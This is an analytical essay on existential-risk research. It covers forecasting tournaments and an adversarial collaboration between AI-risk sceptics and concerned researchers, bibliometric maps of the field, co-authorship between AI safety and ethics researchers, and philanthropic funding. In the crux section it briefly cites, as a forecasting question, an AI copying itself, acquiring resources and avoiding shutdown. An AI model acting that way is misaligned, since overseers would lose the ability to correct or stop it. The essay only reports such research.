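Forecasting tournaments usually reward people whose predictions come true. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that this works poorly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that can stand in for long-run outcomes. For forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and were scored on how accurately they predicted the others' forecasts. The organisers hoped that participants would have to understand their opponents to do well. They also gave prizes for good written explanations.

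Participants refined their individual forecasts over four stages with the help of a team. Experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments only in the later part. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments.

For the forecasts, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
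|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the groups' extinction forecasts is nearly the same for both risks, about eightfold for AI and sevenfold for nuclear weapons. Participants who gave higher forecasts for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Both patterns suggest that people's general outlook on danger influences their forecasts, as does their knowledge of each technology.

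The organisers left questions about engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because the funders were worried about information hazards. They asked about them in a separate survey later, and the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 was 0.01 per cent. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 3.3 per cent, but it includes permanent disasters other than extinction and runs to 2120.

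Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute staff member, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably weaker in the tournament, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

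*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of discussion. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others.

### Why so few people moved

The participants may not have argued enough. In a comment under the institute's announcement, one said they had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they had ever done so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. Another described their team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. A third commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.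 In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and could not absorb them in a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions.

Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation for the result, which they think would be puzzling if people had weighed evidence as Bayesians. People may instead have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and done so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, the researchers report that people who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The same people overestimated how worried others were.

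Skill at predicting other people was strongly linked to low forecasts of extinction from any cause by 2100, according to figures in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Superforecasters in the best fifth at predicting others gave 0.4 per cent, and those in the worst fifth gave 7 per cent. For experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. The paper infers that the people who plausibly best understood their opponents' arguments thought the risk was lower.

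A more mundane explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so anyone far from the typical view will predict others badly, whether or not they understand the arguments. Most of the forecasts were close to zero, so outliers could only be high. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting each other, possibly because they are a small social group who often discuss forecasts. For AI risk, the top fifth of the experts was only five people.

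### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which opponents agree on questions and methods to find or test the sources of their disagreement. The institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, partly to see whether more time and better advocates would produce the agreement that the tournament had not. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project at length. The study was then published in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

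Eleven people were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts. The institute chose them from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent and had explained their forecasts well. The other eleven were "concerned" researchers whom the institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended the first candidates for this group, and the institute then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

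Critics of the tournament had complained that nobody in it could make the case for AI risk well, so it was reasonable to ask a funder of AI-risk work for names. But the funder therefore helped choose who spoke for one side, and the concerned group was not a sample of worried experts. The choice of sceptics may matter more for the result. They had already argued for months in the tournament and still gave figures below 1 per cent, so the institute was trying to persuade people whom similar arguments had failed to persuade.

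The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and other material recommended by its staff. Most also attended three question sessions with specialists. For eight weeks the two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with a member of the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in a few times when discussion became combative. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

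The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual output below a trillion dollars, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
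| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Most participants changed their estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. But the most worried sceptic's final estimate was still lower than that of the least worried member of the concerned group.

Even the drop from 25 to 20 per cent is poor evidence that arguing helped. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts gave the policy response as their reason. A fourth cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, a fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the last gave no reason. There was no comparison group of similar people who spent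 those two months apart from the sceptics, so nobody can say how much the median would have fallen anyway.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the lack of convergence. At the end of the study they asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the summaries mostly matched what the other side said for itself. Both groups, for example, listed the difficulty of killing every last person as a reason for lower risk. But the sceptics' summaries left out at least one of the concerned group's arguments, that survival would require many things to go right, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. This argument mirrors the sceptics' argument that extinction would require many things to go wrong. People who treat one outcome as normal see the other as a long chain of unlikely steps, and a sceptic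 could repeat most of the concerned group's points without seeing the problem from that group's starting point.

### The search for cruxes

Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, each an event that would or would not happen within a few years, usually by 2030. The institute turned 33 of them into forecasting questions that took people about ten minutes each, and chose four for about an hour's work. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. From these figures the institute calculated how much the answer to each question should change one person's estimate of the risk, and how much it should narrow the gap between two people's estimates.

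The best question for narrowing the gap was whether, before 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive answer would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. A negative answer would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Yet for the median pair of opponents, the expected reduction in the gap was only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

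Arithmetic explains part of this. A consistent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by the chance of each. A consistent sceptic who gives 0.1 per cent can therefore expect at most a 10 per cent chance of ever going above 1 per cent, and at most a 0.5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 per cent.

The answer to a question also can't narrow the gap between two people's forecasts, on average, if they agree on how likely each answer is. Suppose Ana puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and Ben at 1 per cent, and both think there is an even chance that an AI will pass some test of dangerous abilities. If it passes, Ana's estimate rises to 30 per cent and Ben's to 1.8. If it fails, hers falls to 10 and his to 0.2. The gap will be either 28.2 or 9.8 points, which averages 19, the same as before.

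Now suppose Ana thinks the AI has an 80 per cent chance of passing and Ben thinks 20 per cent. If it passes, Ana moves to 24 per cent and Ben to 3. If it fails, they move to 4 and 0.5. If the true chance of passing is 50 per cent, the expected gap between them falls to about 12 points. This is why a double crux has to be a claim that the two people disagree about. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the next few years of AI but disagreed about extinction, so settling a near-term question would do little to narrow that disagreement.

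The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group's best ones were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Research that settled one group's doubts would often not change the other group's views. Some commonly debated topics, including the near-term effects of AI on the economy, were weak cruxes for both.

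For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, though they can't rule out social pressure. Either way, the forecasts partly reflected deference, and the two sides deferred to different people. If participants had each given one forecast based on their own impression and another after deferring to others, the study could have shown how much of the gap between the groups came from deference.

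The list of cruxes has other limits. Participants did not say what they would think if several of the events happened together, and a combination might change their views much more than any single event. They may also have interpreted the same descriptions differently. When asked about a system that "resists being shut down", someone who expects dangerous AI might picture one that defies powerful governments, while a sceptic might picture a harmless one that only technically meets the definition.

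### What they still disagreed about

Some of the disagreement was about time. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100; the median probability was 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, of AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

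The agreement over a thousand years is easy to overrate, because the question covered more outcomes as well as more time. The groups still disagreed widely when the institute widened only the outcome and kept the date at 2100. The concerned group gave a median probability of 32 per cent that more than 60 per cent of humanity would die within a five-year period, while the sceptics gave 1 per cent.

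Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to general outlooks. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that sceptics thought the world was more resilient and that views also differed on humanity's ability to coordinate and regulate AI.

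The concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. Readers of the institute's summary questioned whether this was a difference in outlook. One asked whether the concerned group trusted such arguments on other subjects or only on this one, where they might be defending an idea they were attached to. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history must explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. The study covered only one topic, so it cannot settle this.

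*Why They Disagree* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It finds that they differ mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about morals. But the 2023 participants were answering forecasting questions, so moral disagreements had little chance to appear in their results. A question about how much economic growth to give up for a safer transition might have divided them differently.

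### The first forecasts to come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Those 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference between them. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public.

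Individual forecasters did not beat either of two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

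AI progress surprised both groups, and the superforecasters more. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

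On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts did so by more. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The results on the two subjects suggest that experts expect faster change than superforecasters do, and were more accurate where change came quickly.

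The AI results are therefore some evidence against the superforecasters' judgement of how fast AI would progress, but weaker evidence about extinction. All four questions concern the same few years of rapid progress, so they amount to much less than four separate tests. The two groups also disagree about more than pace. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. The superforecasters' figure was therefore still a sixth of the experts' when both groups assumed the faster timeline.

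Neither side was more accurate overall on the 38 questions. Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their forecasts of any of the long-term risks. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AI with general human-level abilities exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

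### Working together without agreeing

Lasting disagreement is common when researchers collaborate with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects and asked whether either side had shifted its beliefs. About 34 per cent reported a shift, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Respondents rarely gave up their original theory, but some had learned the conditions under which each side's theory holds. The results are self-reported and come from people who chose to join these projects, so they probably make the method look better than it is.

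The institute's experiments measured changes in belief, which don't reliably indicate whether people can cooperate. In surveys before and after the 2022 tournament, participants divided an imaginary extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although their forecasts of extinction from AI differed eightfold. The two groups differed on a third question, about how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks. In the second survey, the superforecasters put nuclear war first on this question.

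People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree that it is worth reducing. Suppose some research would halve the chance of extinction from AI this century. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save roughly 15 million lives in expectation at the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 per cent, and 120 million at the experts' median of 3 per cent. Either number would justify a good deal of spending. One sceptic in the 2023 project said that a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of losing most of humanity both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". This agreement may not extend to costly measures such as a long halt to AI development, which could look worthwhile if the risk is 3 per cent but excessive if it is 0.38 per cent.

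Most of the opponents in 2023 also got on reasonably well. Seven of the eleven sceptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not. The institute had picked people partly for being collaborative and gave them moderators, so opponents in the field probably get on less well on their own.

Other formats aim to produce a joint proposal rather than change forecasts. In *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy*, Boeree presents one in which two opponents first debated whether governments should regulate AI. They then had to make the best case for each other's view, criticize their own, and look for a solution that combined the two. She calls the format experimental and gives no measure of its effects.

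The 2022 and 2023 participants were paid volunteers. They risked little by admitting a mistake, whereas a researcher who admits one at work may risk a grant or a friendship. They also had little reason to compromise, because they never had to decide anything together. Two people who must share a budget may agree on how to divide it without either changing a forecast, and opponents in the field have written joint articles on similar terms.

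## What publication records show about who works with whom

Researchers can use the public record of joint articles to study cooperation without recruiting volunteers for an experiment. They can look at who has written papers with whom, or compare the works that different papers cite.

### Shared references and shared authors

Bibliographic coupling measures how similar two documents are by the references they share. Suppose a paper on volcanic eruptions and another on nuclear winter both cite Ord's *The Precipice* and a little-known study of grain stores. The simplest version of the measure gives the pair one point for each shared reference, for a score of 2. Fractional counting, a more careful version, divides each point by the number of documents in the collection that cite the reference. If 100 documents cite *The Precipice* and only these two cite the grain study, the score is 1/100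 plus 1/2, or 0.51. The grain study counts fifty times as much as *The Precipice* because many people in the field cite Ord, while two people who both found the same little-known study are probably working on similar problems.

Co-authorship is more direct evidence of cooperation, since people who sign the same paper have normally had to agree on a text. Scholars still argue about what counts as collaboration, but *Collaboration Effect by Co-Authorship on Academic Citation and Social Attention of Research* (2022) treats co-authorship as a proxy that others can verify. Author lists can leave out colleagues who commented on drafts and include laboratory heads who hardly read them.

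Two papers can have a high coupling score even if their authors have never met. A rebuttal can also have a high coupling score with the paper it criticizes, because the two usually cite many of the same sources.

### How nine researchers mapped the field

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic review of the field's publications. It used bibliographic coupling, which links documents that cite the same references. In July 2024 the team searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They set aside roughly half, which shared too few references with the rest to connect to the main group, and used software to sort the others into clusters. The nine researchers then read titles and abstracts and dropped a cluster if most of them thought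 it irrelevant, for example because it used "existential risk" for the danger an illness poses to one patient. After further exclusions, 1,105 documents remained, in ten clusters.

The clusters are foundations (definitions and general arguments), artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, global resilience and food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies. About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI, and climate change is a close second.

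The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Some of these mention the terms only in passing, but a separate bibliography that researchers tagged by hand shows the same trend. The total fell in 2020, even though papers on pandemics increased. Jehn and colleagues suggest that people studying other risks turned to COVID-19.

In a report accompanying the preprint *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2024), an anonymous referee found the methods solid but said they rely on a good deal of subjective judgement. Another team would probably not get exactly the same clusters.

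The automatic steps also placed Cremer and Kemp's critique of the field among the unconnected documents, which the team then searched by hand for anything important. Jehn and colleagues say that most of these documents shared few references with the main group, but that some reference lists in OpenAlex are missing or incorrect. A faulty list seems the likelier explanation for Cremer and Kemp, since much of their paper discusses Bostrom and Ord. Without the search by hand, someone might have concluded from the data that the field's critics and founders do not read the same things.

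### Which clusters cite the same works

The foundations cluster shares the most references with the clusters on AI and climate change. Jehn and colleagues attribute the overlap with AI to early scholars who were especially interested in that risk and cited work on it when they discussed general concepts. The food security cluster also shares many references with foundations, because the early general papers directly inspired it. The other, smaller clusters share more with one another than with foundations. Climate change is the cluster most evenly connected to the rest, and every pair of clusters shares at least a few references.

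People who study different risks draw on some of the same literature, but that does not mean they agree or cooperate. The food-security cluster contains both *The Precipice* and the volcano paper by Mani and her co-authors, although Ord and Mani approach the subject differently. The AI cluster also includes both papers that call AI an existential risk and papers that call the danger overstated. Bibliographic coupling can at most show that opponents are reading some of the same work. That is useful to know because arguments are harder to settle between people with no shared reading.

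Nuclear war has no cluster, although scientists have studied it longer than most of the other subjects. Xia and colleagues' work on famine after a nuclear war is missing from the data, probably because it belongs to an older research community with its own vocabulary. Jehn's own search missed a paper he led on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because the paper uses neither search term. The data also contain little on asteroids or ecosystem collapse, two subjects with large literatures elsewhere.

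The search terms therefore determine who counts as a member of the field. A search will find a philosopher who compares definitions of existential risk, but it may miss a biologist who develops a vaccine because she fears human extinction if her paper doesn't mention that motive. Much technical work on AI is also missing because it appears on internet forums rather than in journals. Such a map probably exaggerates the share of general discussion in the field and misses some cooperation on practical problems.

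### A few authors, mostly in two countries

Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have written the most documents in the ten clusters. Many of the other prolific authors work on food security. Small groups have produced most of the publications in the food security and foundations clusters, while the other clusters have many more authors for their size. Several of the most prolific people work or worked at CSER, GCRI, the now closed FHI, or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe.

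A small group of authors can make a cluster look more coherent than it is. Someone who writes ten papers on emergency food will probably cite many of the same works in each, so the papers will be strongly linked. In the software's output, this looks the same as ten independent teams that have all read each other. A large output also doesn't imply influence. At another referee's request, Jehn and colleagues added a discussion of impact, in which they used citations and OpenAlex's relevance scores to pick out Bostrom, Ord and Milan Ćirković, who edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom.

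Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute about 60 per cent of the publications. Authors in Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute substantially, and very few authors come from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Nearly all the main organisations and conferences are also in the United States or the United Kingdom, so a researcher in Nairobi or Jakarta has few chances to meet future co-authors.

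About 75 per cent of the authors are men. In food security the figure is about 85 per cent, and only pandemics and biotechnology come close to equal numbers. None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. Jehn and colleagues used software that guesses gender from first names and recognises only men and women, which is crude but probably good enough for rough totals. They suggest causes including the field's roots in philosophy and technical subjects with few women, biased professional networks, and a lack of women in leadership. Publication counts cannot separate these causes. That would require comparing each cluster with the disciplines it recruits from, to see whether women are rarer in the cluster or leave it sooner.

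### The lack of a common journal

No journal regularly publishes work from all ten clusters. *Futures* and *AI & Society* look most like field-wide journals, but *Futures* has that position only because of work in the foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* because of work in the clusters on AI and on reasoning about risk.

This matters for cooperation because journals also introduce researchers to each other's work. Reviewers learn what people in neighbouring fields are doing and object to methods that would not be accepted in their own. If climate researchers and AI researchers publish in separate places, each group can keep using a method that the other knows to be weak. Newcomers also have no obvious place to find the field's best work or submit a paper that covers several risks.

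Jehn and colleagues recommend more conferences, especially outside the United States and Britain, and perhaps a journal that is free for both readers and authors. They also suggest regular workshops between clusters, mentoring programmes, regional research centres and funding for researchers in other countries. They want more work on neglected subjects such as nuclear war and ecosystem collapse, though not less on AI. They advise scholars to call the field "global catastrophic risk", because "existential risk" also appears in papers about sick patients and struggling industries, which makes the relevant research hard to find.

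They are less sure about the journal than about the conferences. They concede that the field may still be too small for one, and that, being interdisciplinary, it might do better to publish in other disciplines' journals and build connections there. Zollman's model gives another reason for caution, since a journal that everyone reads would spread its mistakes to everyone. That risk seems minor for now because the clusters are unlikely to have too much contact, but it would grow if a few editors came to decide what the whole field reads.

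Some of the review's authors have taken sides in the disputes they describe. Luke Kemp is one of the two critics who named the techno-utopian approach. He and two other authors work at CSER, while Jehn and one more work at ALLFED, which would benefit if donors gave more attention to risks other than AI. The review presents the food-security cluster, ALLFED's own subject, as a successful example of drawing on several fields. Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the field, paid for the study. These connections don't make the counts wrong, and the team has published its code and data so that others can check them, but the interpretation deserves more caution. The second referee, for instance, rejected the preprint's claim that AI dominates the literature because of the field's origins, pointing out that Bostrom's 2002 paper has only a paragraph on AI. The revised passage says that AI received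 major attention in much of the early work that followed Bostrom's paper.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers have studied co-authorship most closely in AI. AI safety researchers try to make systems reliable and controllable, in some cases because they fear human extinction. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that are already happening, such as biased hiring software. Some ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is hurting now. Some safety researchers complain that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to build into a system.

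Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. The study appeared as a preprint and then in conference proceedings in July 2026. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove papers on other subjects. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. About 45 per cent contained only safety keywords, 46 per cent only ethics keywords, and 9.5 per cent both. They determined each author's position from the scores of their papers. The author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

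They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the camps counts against each of them but only once in the total. These three figures imply that about 51 per cent of collaborations would have stayed within a camp if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp.

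The method accounts for some of the large gap between 51 and 83 per cent. Authors get their labels from their papers, so when two people write a safety paper together, it moves both of their labels towards safety. Someone whose papers contain only safety keywords cannot have written with someone whose papers contain only ethics keywords, because their joint paper would have to fit both descriptions. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, but this does not correct for the problem because it breaks the link between labels and papers. A fairer test would label each author by the papers they wrote without the co-author in question.

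The labels are also rough. "AI governance" is an ethics keyword and "existential risk" is a safety keyword, so a paper on governing AI to prevent extinction counts as mixed. Just over half of the 4,564 authors have mixed records, which fits poorly with the idea of two closed camps. The safety list also includes terms such as "jailbreaking" (tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules) and "interpretability", so many of the safety authors may have no particular interest in existential risk.

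The pair also asked how many people connect the two camps. If Ana and Chen have never written together but both have written with Ben, the shortest path from Ana to Chen runs through Ben. They found the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors and counted how many ran through the people with the most co-authors. The table compares the results with those for randomly shuffled labels.

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
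|---|---|---|
| Paths between camps that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Paths between camps that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The top 1 per cent is about 46 people, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the camps depends on a few individuals. (Their abstract attributes the figure for the top 5 per cent to papers, but their results count authors.) Contact between two groups picked at random depends on a few individuals almost as heavily. A few people at AI conferences have very many co-authors, so most paths between researchers run through them, including paths within each camp.

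The last row is better evidence of a divide, since fewer pairs are connected than chance would predict. But the share is even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be connected to a random safety researcher than to a random colleague in ethics. Part of the apparent distance between the camps arises because ethics researchers are less connected to each other.

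Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two groups' topics overlap a good deal. For example, both want to understand how opaque models reach their outputs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analysed the texts of 3,555 papers and found, among other differences, that ethics papers have long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers mostly deal with risks that future AI capabilities may pose. They propose that the two sides work together on "bridging problems" that concern both. Their results don't rule out the possibility that joint papers are lacking because people with different specialities seldom have a reason to write one. Comparing safety and ethics with two neighbouring specialities that are not in conflict would help to show how much of the separation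 comes from hostility.

*What holds AI safety together?*, another co-authorship study, covers 200 selected papers on safety alone. More than 95 per cent of the authors belong to a single connected network, although academics and company researchers form distinct groups. One shared paper is enough to join two large groups, so the single network is weaker evidence of a close community than it may seem. People who listed different employers on different papers make up less than 10 per cent of the authors but more than 60 per cent of those in the top quarter for connecting others. Most of them changed jobs in mid-career, and they may well carry contacts from one employer to the next. But people with many papers also have more chances both to list a second employer and to connect others, which could explain some of the pattern.

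None of these studies can isolate the effect of a norm or a funder, because none compares co-authorship before and after either changed. FHI's closure in April 2024 allows a similar comparison. If its former staff keep writing together as often as before, the institute probably mattered less to their cooperation than their friendships and shared interests did. Jehn and colleagues downloaded their data three months after the closure, which was too early to see any effect.

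A change in conference rules could provide another test. Roytburg and Miller want conferences to hold joint sessions and doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. Such a requirement would itself produce more mixed papers, so a more useful measure would be whether the same people kept writing together when they were no longer required to.

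## What grant records show about funders and their influence

Many funders of existential-risk research publish lists of their grants, showing who paid whom and roughly what for. The lists also cover two occasions, in 2022 and 2024, when a large donor suddenly stopped paying. These losses are the closest thing the field has to an experiment on how funders affect research, but hardly anyone has measured the results.

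### Who pays

The largest funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple still supply most of its money. Existential risk is only one of the causes it funds. Berger (2024), writing as its head, put its giving across all causes at more than $750 million a year.

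Among existential risks, AI has the best funding figures. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the EA Forum, lists what philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they are likely to give in 2026. Many of the numbers are the compiler's best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
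| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |

The bulletin also lists about $3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, and about $10 million from another small fund. On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the listed money for AI safety in 2025. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, its share will fall to about 56 per cent even though its giving will more than double, because giving by Longview and the OpenAI Foundation will grow faster.

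Longview mainly advises rich donors on where to give, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, one of CSER's founders. Neither has a large endowment of its own. According to a copy of SFF's homepage on the Longterm Wiki, SFF organised about $152 million in gifts and grants between 2019 and 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth depends on the success of a company whose products many people in the field regard as a source of existential risk. Researchers who want AI companies to stop building more capable systems may hesitate to apply for its grants, or doubt they would succeed. A list of the foundation's grants won't settle whether they are right, because it leaves out people who never applied.

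### What the total leaves out

The three-quarters share covers only listed philanthropy, which is much narrower than all spending on AI safety. The bulletin leaves out government grants, AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, and the Future of Life Institute, which makes its own grants. Researchers employed by companies don't appear in any grant database, even when their work is important.

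Universities' contributions are also hard to count. Universities pay salaries and provide offices, but some of their research depends on the same philanthropists, so adding university budgets to the philanthropic total would count some of the money twice. In 2025, for example, SFF recommended $170,000 for a laboratory at Cornell and $311,000 for an AI governance programme at Oxford.

The $400 million figure for Coefficient Giving could be too low or too high. It covers only grants the organisation has made public, and the compiler doesn't know how much more it gave privately. But it also includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, so some of the money may have gone to other work. Some money also appears in two rows, because funders on the list give to one another. The compiler thinks this makes little difference overall.

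Changes over time are even less certain. The Longterm Wiki quotes a LessWrong overview that put Open Philanthropy's 2023 spending on AI safety at about $46 million. A rise to $400 million in two years would be almost ninefold, and some of that increase is probably due to differences in what the two figures include.

There is no comparable list for the other risks, but SFF's grants give some idea of how funding is divided among them. Its 2025 round recommended $34.33 million in grants. Two related biosecurity projects, SecureBio and SecureDNA, together received about $2.25 million. ALLFED, the food-security group, received $30,000, less than 0.1% of the total. Yet people at ALLFED are among the most prolific authors in the field, so its publications are distributed quite differently from its funding.

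### The collapse of the Future Fund

In 2022 Open Philanthropy briefly seemed likely to have a rival of its own size. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised to give away all his wealth, which Fortune (2022) put at more than $22 billion at one point. His Future Fund opened in late February. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its own report. That was more than SFF gave in its first six years. About $34 million went to effective altruism, $30 million to biological risks and recovery from catastrophe, and $20 million to AI.

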